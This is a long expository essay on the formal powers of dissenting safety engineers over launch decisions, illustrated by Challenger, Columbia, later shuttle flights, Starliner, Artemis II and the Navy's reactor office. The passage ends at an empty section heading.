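# How Organizations Give Dissenting Safety Staff Power Over Launches

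## What it takes for an objection to stop a launch

Organizations that run dangerous technology depend on staff who know how it might fail. Many give these staff a formal way to object to a launch, and a few let them stop one. Here, a launch is any act that exposes people to the risk, such as a rocket flight, the restart of a reactor, the approval of a drug or the release of an AI model. Objectors usually have to oppose line management, which is responsible for delivering the project on time and within budget. NASA, the US Navy's reactor program, nuclear regulators, airlines, hospitals, Israeli military intelligence and the companies that train the most capable AI models all have different rules for who may object and who may overrule an objection. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 is one of the best-documented cases of an objection failing to stop a launch.

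### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, asked NASA by telephone not to launch the next morning. The boosters were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them against the burning gas inside. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and the forecast for the launch pad was as low as 18 °F. On the coldest previous flight, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53 °F and hot gas had blown past the inner ring. In *Telecon Meeting*, his account of the day, the engineer Boisjoly traces his opposition to his inspection of the hardware from that flight. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch below 53 °F.

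The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later reconstructed the call from testimony. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, said he was appalled by the recommendation against launching but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, complained that Thiokol was writing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight. Someone pointed out that soot had also passed an O-ring in a launch at 75 °F. NASA asked Roger Boisjoly to quantify the danger, and he could not.

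Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued with photographs and a sketch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives then agreed to recommend launching. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer who had opposed the launch, still regrets keeping quiet. "I wish I'd have said, 'There's a dissenting view here,'" he says in Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026).

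Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission that he had refused to sign the new recommendation. Joe Kilminster, a vice president in Utah, signed it and faxed it over. McDonald kept arguing, also citing ice on the pad and rough seas in the booster recovery area, and the NASA managers in the room said they would pass his concerns on "in an advisory capacity". Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven crew members.

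Hardy's statement meant that Thiokol could have stopped the launch by maintaining its objection. But that decision was the company's, and its engineers could only advise. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". The booster contract was worth $800 million, was up for renewal that year, and carried a $10 million penalty if the boosters caused a delay. But Mason and Lund remembered the private discussion as a rational weighing of inconclusive data. Boisjoly himself accepted that managers were entitled to hear an engineer out and then decide.

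He could not accept that the burden of proof had been reversed. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That night, Lund testified, its managers instead tried to show that the motor would fail, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." The evidence was too thin for either side to prove its case, so whichever side had the burden of proof was going to lose.

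### Five kinds of power

The powers that organizations give objectors differ mainly in how a determined manager can get past an objection. The table lists these powers from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What its holder can do | How the launch can still go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent channel | Record a disagreement through a formal route that obliges someone to answer | Nothing in the channel holds it back |
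| Advisory review | Examine the launch and recommend for or against it | Line management rejects the recommendation |
| Required sign-off | Withhold an agreement without which the launch cannot proceed | A superior finds another signer or waives the rule |
| Veto | Refuse, and the person who wants to launch cannot overrule the refusal | The holder relents, or someone higher up removes the holder |
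| Stop-work right | Halt the task in hand, whatever the worker's rank, until someone has checked the concern | The check clears it |

An override is a decision to go ahead despite a recorded safety objection. Thiokol's executives overrode their engineers, but NASA, strictly speaking, did not override anyone at Thiokol, because the company's final recommendation was to launch.

The shuttle program already had some of these powers on paper. Weather in the recovery area was an advisory matter, so the rules required managers only to discuss it, and Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, discussed it and proceeded. Contractors had to certify in writing that their hardware was ready, but McDonald's refusal shows how a required sign-off can fail when a second person's signature will do. (Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign, and that Kilminster signed all such papers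 anyway.) After a booster came back in 1985 with damage to a secondary O-ring, NASA placed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying, on later flights. This bar was hardly stronger than advice, because line management could lift it without anyone above knowing. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and the officials above him never heard of the constraint or the waivers.

The stop-work right is last in the table because people of any rank can use it and it takes effect at once. However, it lasts only until somebody has checked the concern, and it suits a job under way, such as a surgical operation or a repair, better than a decision that committees prepare over months.

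### Formal and real authority

What people can do in practice depends not only on their formal powers but also on what they know and who can remove them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

In one model of authority, a superior and a subordinate must choose among projects whose payoffs neither knows at the start. Each can put effort into investigating. The superior learns the payoffs with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*. The superior holds formal authority, so if she learns the payoffs, she picks the project she likes best. If only he learns them, she approves whatever he proposes, because she might pick something worse herself. She therefore decides in a share *E* of cases and he decides in a share (1 − *E*)*e*. With invented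 values of 0.2 for *E* and 0.9 for *e*, she decides in 20 cases out of 100 and he decides in 72. In the other 8, neither knows the payoffs and nothing goes ahead. In the 72 cases he decides, she gets, on average, only a fraction of what her favorite project would have brought her, and that fraction shrinks as their interests diverge.

Overload and urgency both lower *E*, and both are common the night before a launch. Aldrich, Jesse Moore (the head of NASA's space flight office) and Gene Thomas (the launch director) made the decision to launch Challenger, and each had the right to stop it. All three told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, had decided not to pass it up the chain, and Mulloy considered it a matter for his own level. Thomas testified that he would not have launched below 53 °F if he had had the information.

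The result that an uninformed superior rubber-stamps proposals assumes, as Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote, that no project the subordinate might sensibly propose would do her real harm. If one would, and she can verify evidence, she has some leverage even though she is uninformed. She can withhold approval until the subordinate shows her that the proposed project is not the harmful one. Shuttle readiness reviews were meant to work this way, with the contractor proving that its hardware was fit to fly. The reviews lost that protection once NASA's managers treated flying as the default.

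In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ widely from his superior's does better to withhold information from her, because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. The commission found something close to this at Marshall, whose managers tended to keep serious problems in-house and solve them there. A stronger veto may therefore leave a reviewer less informed, unless the reviewer has a separate source of information.

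An objection's force also depends on who can remove the objector. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999) starts from the premise that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority resides only at the top. Subordinates then have power only through an informal understanding, which lasts while both sides find it worth keeping. That seems a little too strong, since overturning a decision in writing, or in front of a regulator, is harder for a boss than doing so in a private caucus. But it fits Thiokol well enough. After McDonald told the commission about the engineers' objections, the company demoted him, according to Michigan Public's *Remembering Allan McDonald* (2021). It reversed course only under outside pressure, after a resolution in Congress threatened its NASA contracts, and then made him a vice president in charge of redesigning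 the joints. After losing a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, NASA gave technical authority, meaning power over technical requirements and exceptions to them, to people outside line management. The release-review bodies inside AI companies, which examine a model's risks before release, raise the same question of who appoints the reviewers and who can dismiss them.

### The chain from danger to delay

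An objection stops a dangerous launch only if someone sees the danger, says so, and the objection holds. The probabilities of these steps multiply, so a low probability at any step makes the overall probability low. In an invented example, 5 of every 100 launches are dangerous, and reviewers on average recognize 4 of those and wrongly suspect 9.5 of the 95 safe ones.

| | Dangerous launches (of 5) | Safe launches (of 95) |
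|---|---|---|
| Reviewers suspect a danger | 4 | 9.5 |
| Stopped or delayed if they voice every objection and all of them bind | 4 | 9.5 |
| Stopped or delayed if they voice half and a quarter of those hold | 0.5 | about 1.2 |

Although these reviewers catch 80% of the dangerous launches and raise a false alarm on only 10% of the safe ones, just 4 of their 13.5 suspicions, about 30%, are right, because dangerous launches are rare. A manager who overrides them all will be right seven times in ten. His record will look even better, because a dangerous launch does not always end in disaster. If one in five did (another invented figure), about 94 of every 100 overrides would pass without an accident, and each of those would seem to confirm his judgment.

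The shuttle flew two dozen missions while evidence of O-ring damage built up. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance," as Michigan Public recounts, meaning that a known fault came to seem acceptable because it had not yet caused a catastrophe. Even on the fatal flight, most of the seals worked. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, told Boisjoly that a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, since five of them did not.

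Under either regime in the table, there are about 2.4 delays to safe launches for each dangerous launch stopped. Binding objections are therefore justified if preventing one dangerous launch matters more than avoiding about 2.4 such delays. That is an easy judgment for a shuttle carrying seven people, but it may not be for a drug that dying patients are waiting for. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) develops a theory of organizational reliability based on both kinds of error, missed dangers and false alarms, and applies it to NASA before and after the accident.

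The arithmetic also assumes that correct and mistaken objections are equally likely to stand. A manager who investigates and can tell them apart makes better decisions than the reviewers, and that is the best argument for letting line management override objections. That argument depends on the manager having evidence that the reviewers lack, and Thiokol's executives mostly had the same inconclusive data that the engineers had shown them.

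An objection can be voiced freely and still fail to stop a launch if managers don't hear it as a recommendation against launching. On the morning of the Challenger launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, was worried about ice on the pad, and its representative told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Rocco Petrone, the president of Rockwell's Space Transportation Systems Division, thought this was a recommendation against launching. Horace Lamberth, NASA's director of shuttle engineering, said it did not come across as Rockwell's usual "no-go". The ice did not cause the accident, but the Presidential Commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous and also faulted NASA for appearing to want a contractor to prove that launching was unsafe.

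### When an objection changed the outcome

It is easy to claim afterwards that dissent altered a launch, so such claims need a test. An objection changed the outcome if the organization had planned a launch, someone had recorded the objection beforehand, the organization then stopped, delayed or altered the launch, and the decision-maker or an inquiry gives the objection as the reason. NASA's postponement of Challenger on 27 January does not meet this test, because the cause was crosswind. Neither do concerns first raised after an accident, or a release delayed for commercial reasons while someone was protesting.

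If Lund had held out, Challenger would have been a documented case of an objection stopping a launch. Thiokol's charts were on record beforehand, and Hardy had said that he would not fly against the contractor's advice. The shuttle would probably have flown a few days later with the same joint design, since Marshall's resident manager at the launch site expected milder mornings by Thursday. Thiokol might have paid its penalty, and no one could have shown that the engineers had saved seven lives.

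An accident leads to an inquiry with the power to call witnesses, but no inquiry follows when an accident is prevented. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from a remark that also appears in The Systems Thinker's *Superstitious Learning*, which criticizes companies for rewarding people who put out fires over those who prevent them. The objector therefore has little reason to write up a success, and the manager who gave way has even less.

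Another reason strong reviewers leave few traces is that people do not propose what they know will fail. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who measures authority by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates must correct for this self-censorship. A project manager who expects a refusal fixes the problem first or never asks for the launch. A reviewer whom everyone respects and a reviewer whom nobody dares to speak to can therefore both have stopped zero launches. Telling them apart takes evidence from earlier in the process, such as drafts that changed before the review and filed objections that someone else had to answer.

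## NASA after Columbia: technical authority and the launches that tested it

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. Less than two minutes later, a piece of insulating foam came off its external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers suspected damage and asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but never got them. On 1 February the shuttle broke up during re-entry, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in its *Report Volume I* (2003), blamed NASA's organization as much as the foam. Most of the power that dissenting staff now have over NASA's launches grew out of the board's recommendations.

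### The request for photographs

NASA's photo analysts saw the strike on the second day of the flight, when they reviewed the launch video. They reported that a large, fast piece of debris had hit the underside of the left wing near its leading edge, and the board later called their first estimates remarkably accurate. But the analysts had no clear image of the impact, so the head of their group asked management to seek pictures from outside NASA. Other people made two more requests. The pictures would have come from US intelligence assets, and nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what those assets could do.

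The Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analyzing the impact, sent one of the requests for photos through the engineering directorate at Johnson Space Center because they felt more comfortable with their own superiors than with the shuttle program's managers. Managers therefore took it for something engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed. They asked who wanted the photos and whether anyone had a "mandatory requirement" for them. When no photos came, the team thought management had refused. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had not meant their decision as a final answer to the team.

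The managers wanted proof that the foam strike had made the shuttle unsafe, and the engineers needed the pictures to prove it. Thiokol's engineers had lost their argument against launching Challenger under the same reversed burden of proof. Without pictures, the team estimated the tile damage with a program called Crater, although the foam was 400 times larger than the debris Crater was designed to model. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles, but the engineers judged that it was overestimating.

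Pictures of the damage might have saved Columbia's crew. NASA calculated for the board that Atlantis, the next shuttle in line, could have been ready to launch by 10 February without skipping any tests, and that Columbia's crew could have survived until 15 February. For a rescue to work, managers would have had to know by the seventh day of the flight that the damage was potentially catastrophic, and everything in a hurried launch would have had to go right. The board considered a rescue no more than conceivable.

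NASA had also passed up a chance to address the foam problem before Columbia's launch. Foam had come off the same part of the tank two flights earlier, and a readiness review had cleared the next shuttle anyway. During Columbia's flight, the head of the Mission Management Team looked up the reasoning behind that clearance and called it "lousy" in an e-mail.

### Safety staff who worked for the program

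Safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam, but the board found them passive in every one. When asked about getting images, the most senior safety official at headquarters deferred to the program's managers.

The board traced this passivity to funding and reporting lines. The shuttle program bought safety services from NASA's centers, so it paid the people who were meant to check it. One official at Johnson held four roles across the center, the program and headquarters, and one of them required him to independently assess his own activities. Investigators had raised the problem with NASA since Challenger. The Presidential Commission asked for an independent safety office in 1986, congressional auditors found in 1990 that NASA still lacked an effective one, and a review team repeated the point in 1999.

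Before it lost Columbia, NASA already required its safety office to sign the Certificate of Flight Readiness, the document that clears a shuttle to fly. But safety staff had no means of doing their own analysis. They could either approve the program's work without checking it or argue in a committee against people who, the board wrote, almost always had "more information and analytic capability". In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had some formal authority but hardly any real authority.

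NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble, but the board concluded that the agency did not work that way.

### The board's two main recommendations

The first recommendation was for an independent technical authority, modeled largely on the Navy's reactor program. It would write the shuttle's technical standards, have sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly, analyze hazards for the whole vehicle and independently verify launch readiness. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

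The emphasis on waivers came from how heavily the shuttle relied on them. NASA listed 4,222 components whose failure would destroy the orbiter and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them were flying on waivers. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

A reviewer who owns the requirements has much more power than one who checks the work afterwards. A checker who finds a problem has to persuade the program to stop. When the requirements belong to someone outside the program, the program has to persuade that person to grant a waiver, or the requirement stands. Under that rule, Lawrence Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint for six flights before Challenger.

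The second recommendation was to give the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct command of the shuttle program's safety staff. The board also discussed a 2002 task force's proposal that NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety body each hold one of three "keys" to each launch. The board wanted an independent body to be able to halt launch preparations, but it did not think the three-key process was a perfect solution.

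### What NASA built

NASA restructured its governance in 2005, and it traces both the technical authority and the protection of dissenting opinions to the Columbia accident board's report (NASA, 2013). The current rules are in a governance handbook, amended in December 2023 (NASA, 2023), and a program-management directive, NPR 7120.5F, issued in 2021.

NASA has two lines of command under the Administrator. Programmatic authority runs through line management, while technical authority runs separately through three chains. The chief engineer heads the engineering chain, the chief of safety and mission assurance heads the safety chain, and the chief health and medical officer heads the crew health chain. Each chief delegates authority to people at the centers, who sit on programs' review boards. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explain that the separation is meant as a check and balance.

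A program that wants relief from a technical requirement must ask the technical authority responsible for that requirement. When a program wants to accept a residual risk to safety or to the mission, the relevant technical authorities must formally concur that the risk is acceptable. If the risk is to people, those people or their representatives must also consent, and the program manager must accept it in his or her own name.

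If an engineer and a program manager cannot settle a disagreement, each takes it to the next level of his or her own chain of command, and so on up to the Administrator. Under the directive, disagreements should be resolved before anyone acts "whenever possible", but a program manager may proceed at risk during the appeal as long as the next level up knows. Technical authority is therefore not a veto, because the Administrator, who also answers for NASA's budget and schedule, can overrule it.

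Anyone on a team can also file a Formal Dissent, which NASA called a Dissenting Opinion until 2020. NASA (2023) defines it as a substantive disagreement with a decision that the person thinks is against the agency's best interests and important enough for higher management to review promptly. The two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. They send this document to the next level of management and notify the level above that. The managers must answer in writing, and their answer goes into the project's record. A dissenter who still disagrees can appeal again, as far as the Administrator. This is a fairly strong dissent channel, but it is separate from safety staff's power to suspend work, a distinction made in NASA's training course *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007).

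These changes would do little for dissenters who still lacked data. In 2003 NASA set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, based at Langley Research Center in Virginia, to run tests and analyses independently of the program under review. People who suspect a problem can bring it there. The center is probably the most direct answer to the board's complaint that safety staff had no data of their own to support their arguments.

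The board had wanted one central body to be the sole source of waivers, but NASA spread that power over three chains and many centers. Funding took much longer to settle. The board had recommended money straight from headquarters, but fifteen years later NASA's internal review, *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), was still assessing whether technical authority needed independent funding. NASA (2018) then approved a plan to define a minimum core of independently funded posts and to look for gaps, including on the health side.

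### STS-121: two refusals and an override

In June 2006 NASA was preparing STS-121, the second shuttle flight after Columbia. It had removed other foam from the tank, but small foam wedges called ice-frost ramps still covered the brackets that held pipes to the tank's side. Engineers believed that a ramp could not shed a piece heavier than 0.2 pounds, but they could not prove it. Spaceflight Now reported that a large chunk of a redesigned ramp blew off in a wind tunnel, while the old ramps lost little foam under the same conditions. Managers therefore shipped the tank with the old ramps.

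Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, opposed that choice. Both voted "no-go" at the flight readiness review in mid-June and declined to concur when they signed the Certificate of Flight Readiness. According to Spaceflight Now, STS-121 was the first shuttle flight with a system that NASA had formally classed as an "unacceptable risk". NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reports that a safety review panel also recommended against flying the ramps as they were, and that a group of propulsion engineers from three centers rated a catastrophe "probable" over the life of the program.

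The phrase "the life of the program" explains some of the disagreement. The shuttle flew 21 times from STS-121 to its retirement in 2011. If each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of a fatal foam strike (an invented figure), the chance of at least one in 21 flights would be about 19%. A manager looking at the next launch and an engineer looking at all the remaining ones could agree on the risk per flight and still disagree on whether to fly.

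NASA Administrator Michael Griffin overruled both chiefs. In *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained*, a collection of his remarks, he argued that with bad luck on the foam, NASA would lose a shuttle but not a crew, because the shuttle would still reach orbit, where the astronauts could attempt a repair or shelter on the space station until a rescue shuttle came. He also argued that NASA had to finish the station before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. Spaceflight Now reported that he said he would look for a way to shut the program down if NASA lost another vehicle.

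O'Connor and Scolese accepted this. Harwood (2006) reported in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* that they wrote by hand on the certificate that they did not oppose the decision to launch, because the crew had a refuge. In a joint statement released by NASA (2006), they repeated that they wanted the ramps redesigned before the launch and did not see a threat to the crew's safe return.

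Griffin overruled his two chiefs only on whether to risk a shuttle. All three agreed, or came to agree, that the crew could survive. Risking a shuttle was a question about money, the station and the future of the program as much as about engineering, and it seems reasonable for an Administrator to decide it. But this defense of the override probably relies too heavily on the agreement about the crew. That agreement assumed that astronauts would find any damage, that the station could support extra people for long enough, and that NASA would launch a second shuttle on short notice, presumably with the same kind of ramps on its tank.

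In the same weeks, Charles Camarda, an astronaut who ran the engineering directorate at Johnson, e-mailed colleagues that NASA had forced him out of that job. He gave no specific reason and a NASA spokesman would not comment, so it is unclear whether the dispute over the launch played a part.

Discovery launched on 4 July, three days late because of weather, and brought its crew home. The objection had not changed the tank or the planned launch date. In the NASA case study *STS-115 Lightning Hot Seat*, Kummer and Stevens (2016) count Discovery's flight, STS-121, as one of the two that returned the shuttle to service. By mid-August, NASA had cleared the next flight.

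The safe landing was only weak evidence that Griffin was right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one engineer puts the chance of losing the shuttle at 1 in 10, another puts it at 1 in 100, and a manager thinks they are equally likely to be right. After one safe flight, the manager should lower the first engineer's chance of being right only from 50% to about 48%, because that engineer also expected a safe flight nine times in ten. It would take 31 safe flights in a row to lower it to 5%, but a loss on the first flight would raise it to 91%.

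A flight does test narrower claims. If engineers predict that no ramp will shed more than 0.2 pounds of foam, cameras on the tank can show that they were wrong even if the flight is safe. Whether Griffin made a good decision depends on what he knew in June, regardless of what happened in July.

### STS-119: a delay that objectors won

In November 2008, one of the space shuttle Endeavour's three flow control valves broke during launch. These valves regulated the hydrogen gas that kept the shuttle's fuel tank at the right pressure. An X-ray on 19 December pointed to the poppet, the tapered plug that moves up and down inside the valve, and inspectors found that a fragment had come off. It was the first such failure in flight, although two poppets had failed in tests in the early 1990s. Only twelve flight-certified valves existed. Nobody had made them for years, and NASA had shut down the equipment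 it used to test new ones. NASA (2013) describes the incident in a case study.

The next flight was STS-119, which Discovery was due to fly on 19 February 2009. At the first readiness review, on 3 February, the engineering and safety organizations wanted much more work done before they would agree to fly. They worried that a loose fragment could puncture a hydrogen line during the climb to orbit. Griffin's argument from 2006 did not apply, because a shuttle that failed on the way up would never reach the station, where the crew could have taken refuge.

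Bill Gerstenmaier, the head of space operations, chaired a second review on 20 February that lasted thirteen hours. Harwood (2009) reported in *Shuttle launch put on hold* that managers could not reach a consensus on whether to launch a week later and left the meeting without a launch date. According to SpaceNews, Gerstenmaier told reporters that NASA needed "a better understanding before flying" and that schedule pressure had not driven the decision.

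NASA (2013) also describes how the leaders of these reviews drew people out. At the end of each important phase, they paused, looked around the room and asked everyone at the central table for specific comments. The contractors then spoke for the parts of the shuttle they were responsible for. On the night before the Challenger launch, nobody had answered when one general question was put to everyone on the telephone line.

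The NASA Engineering and Safety Center's *STS-126 MPS#2 GH2 Flow Control Valve Broken Poppet* covers one part of the technical work, a study of how reliably inspectors could find a crack in a poppet by inducing electric currents in the metal. A program that needs to fly on old valves has to know how far it can trust an inspection that finds no crack. In early March a third review cleared Discovery to fly on the 11th. A hydrogen leak at the launch pad, unrelated to the valves, delayed the launch by four more days. The shuttle flew on 15 March and landed safely.

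Of the four flights, this is the clearest example of an objection that worked. Two organizations objected on the record, the launch slipped by about three weeks, and the review's chair gave missing engineering knowledge as the reason. Discovery might well have survived a launch on 19 February, so its safe landing does not prove that the delay was necessary, just as the safe landing in 2006 did not prove Griffin right. But the delay let NASA learn more about a part that could have killed the crew, and the agency could accept a slip of that length.

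It probably helped that the objectors were asking for time and data. Columbia's engineers had asked for data too, but didn't get it because they first had to show that something was wrong. In 2009 the program could not launch until it had satisfied the engineers.

### Starliner: a good decision from a bad process

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station on 5 June 2024. The mission was a test flight of eight to fourteen days. As Starliner approached the station, five of its thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. Controllers recovered four of them and the capsule docked. NASA then spent the summer deciding whether its astronauts should ride home in it. (The ride home is the launch in question here.)

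Boeing was willing to bring the astronauts back on Starliner, but some NASA engineers doubted that anyone could predict how the thrusters would behave on the way down. Russ DeLoach, the safety chief, said afterwards that for part of the summer there had been no decision to dissent from. The Space Review quotes him as saying that at one stage the question was whether people had the data they needed, and most thought they did not.

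On 24 August NASA decided to bring Starliner home without its crew. SpacePolicyOnline reported that all the NASA organizations polled at the final review agreed, including the three technical authorities and the Engineering and Safety Center. Ken Bowersox, the head of space operations, called it a very close decision and said he had come to think a crewed return was not feasible only in the last week, according to SpaceNews. He could not tell how much the thrusters could be used before they had problems. Wilmore and Williams stayed on the station until March 2025 and came home in a SpaceX capsule.

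From outside, the system seemed to have worked. Steve Stich, who managed the commercial crew program, admitted to "some tension in the room" but denied that there had been shouting. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire, commended NASA's handling of the Starliner flight in its *Annual Report for 2024* (2025), as Tribou reported in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*.

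The investigation that NASA commissioned in February 2025 found a much worse process. Its team interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers, and NASA released the 312-page report a year later. The Space Review's *We failed them* gives a detailed account. Interviewees described yelling in meetings, and one called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". Some felt that leaders in the program and at Boeing were lobbying for a crewed return, and one compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill". The investigators wrote that this had discouraged dissent. Others thought NASA's engineers had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe.

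Some of the people involved thought the reversed burden of proof, which two accident inquiries had condemned, had come back. The objectors won anyway. Unlike Columbia's engineers, they had the whole summer, a way to bring the crew home without Starliner, and technical authorities whose agreement the final review needed.

The panel also revised its view. In December 2025 its member Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut, faulted NASA for not declaring a mishap or a close call soon after the docking. Such a declaration would have given the safety office responsibility for the investigation. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reports that the panel found it was unclear for too long who owned the risk and who could decide. Such confusion can make a formal path for dissent less useful, because staff may not know whose decision they are disputing.

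The more serious failure came before the launch. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights, and tests before the first flight had shown that they might get hotter than their qualification limits. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without fixing the thrusters, and investigators concluded that this decision had mischaracterized the problem's severity. The root causes they identified included a "hands-off approach" in the early years of the contract, which had left NASA without enough data about the capsule, and the program's wish to have two companies able to fly crews, which made people more willing to accept risk. NASA conceded that this wish had influenced engineering decisions, and it classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

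Technical authority depends on technical knowledge, and NASA has less of that knowledge when it buys flights as a service. The panel's next annual report, which NASA released in February 2026, listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. According to SpaceQ, the panel also warned that departures would leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960.

Starliner landed safely in New Mexico in September 2024, but the flight showed that the objectors had been right about the safety margin. A thruster on the crew module failed during the descent, leaving a single working thruster for one axis of control. The investigators wrote that losing that one too would have killed a crew. Asked after the landing whether he stood by the cautious decision, Stich told reporters that such a "retrospective look" was always hard (Fortune, 2024).

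NASA has since said it will not put another crew on Starliner until it understands and fixes the causes. Spaceflight Now (2026) reported that, as of June 2026, even the next uncrewed flight might be a year away.

### Artemis II: an objection from outside

The dispute over Artemis II, the first crewed flight of NASA's Orion capsule, was about the heat shield. The flight took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. Orion's shield has 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material meant to char and wear away evenly as the capsule reenters the atmosphere at temperatures up to 5,000 °F. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, pieces of the charred layer broke off and left cavities.

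NASA's engineers used ground tests to trace the cause of the damage to Artemis I's heat shield, and in December 2024 the agency announced that it would fly the next shield as built and change the re-entry. Artemis I had dipped into the atmosphere, risen again and then come down. Artemis II would make a much less pronounced skip, which NASA expected to prevent the heating that had caused the damage. Paul Hill, who chaired an independent review of the work, strongly endorsed it, according to *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision*. Howard Hu, the Orion program manager, told National Geographic for *Artemis II's last test* that he expected some loss of char, though far less than on Artemis I.

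The best-known objector was Camarda, the engineering chief in 2006, who had flown on the first shuttle mission after Columbia. He argued that NASA did not fully understand the cracking and compared the new trajectory to "playing Russian roulette". He had spent months trying to get NASA's leaders to listen. Because he no longer worked at NASA, he had no vote in its reviews, and the Formal Dissent process is for people inside the agency.

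Jared Isaacman, who became Administrator in December 2025, invited Camarda to headquarters on 8 January 2026, along with two reporters and Danny Olivas, another former astronaut with doubts about the Artemis II heat shield. Camarda writes in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that he was not allowed to present his case, and that Isaacman opened the meeting by declaring the decision final. Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions* quotes a reporter whose account is more favorable to Isaacman. In it, Isaacman accepted the plan at the outset and hoped that access to NASA's experts would ease the critics' concerns, and toward the end the experts agreed to continue the discussion.

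In both versions, Isaacman made up his mind before he heard the objectors, though he had already reviewed the data and talked to NASA's engineers. The meeting could therefore explain his decision but could not easily change it. NASA's real response to the damage was the altered trajectory, which predated the meeting by more than a year.

The capsule splashed down safely in the Pacific on 10 April, and Fortune (2026) wrote that the plan had succeeded. Ed Pope, a heat-shield specialist outside NASA and one of the critics, had told Scientific American before the flight that the mission would probably end well, because he did not believe the risk was above 50%. He still thought the risk was too high, so the safe return does not refute his objection.

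The recovered heat shield is better evidence of whether NASA understood the char loss than the safe landing is. Hu predicted limited loss, and NASA's whole case rested on the model behind that prediction. If the shield lost about as much char as predicted, the engineers understood the problem. Deep cavities like those of 2022 would mean Camarda was right about how little NASA knew, even though the crew got home.

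## Naval Reactors: an independent authority that has lasted

The Columbia board based much of its proposal for an independent technical authority on Naval Reactors, the office responsible for every nuclear reactor in the US Navy's ships. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the office in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years, and it has kept its powers for even longer since he left. Its main equivalents of a launch are a new reactor's first self-sustaining chain reaction, which the director personally authorizes, and the ship's first voyage under nuclear power, which the director supervises. The director is also responsible for the reactor's design, purchase and schedule, so the office is a surprising model for a board that wanted safety kept separate from delivery.

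### One director, two departments

NASA began studying the Navy in August 2002, about six months before it lost Columbia. The NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange produced a report on submarine safety, NASA (2002), and another on Naval Reactors, NASA (2003). The latter explains in detail how the office works, but Naval Reactors' own head of reactor safety helped develop the description and vouched for its accuracy. In 2003 the office was responsible for 103 reactors and had about 380 people at headquarters and 240 in the field. It also had two laboratories, whose 5,500 staff worked only on naval reactors.

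The director is a four-star admiral who serves an eight-year term and holds posts in both the Navy and the Energy Department. Naval Reactors manages its own projects and places its own contracts, so the people building the rest of a ship can't trade the reactor's safety for an earlier delivery. Its three main contractors earn a fixed fee with no bonuses. The director interviews every officer who applies to operate a reactor and decides whom to accept. Operators must requalify every two years, and a board examines each ship's engineering crew every year against the director's standards.

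The director also gets a lot of information that has not passed through line management. The field offices at shipyards and laboratories belong to headquarters, and their heads speak privately with the director at least every two weeks. Their monitors visit shipyard work unannounced, on any shift, and can stop an unsafe operation. Captains of nuclear ships write to the director every quarter. These practices seem designed to keep the director from becoming the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model.

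### The order that outlived Rickover

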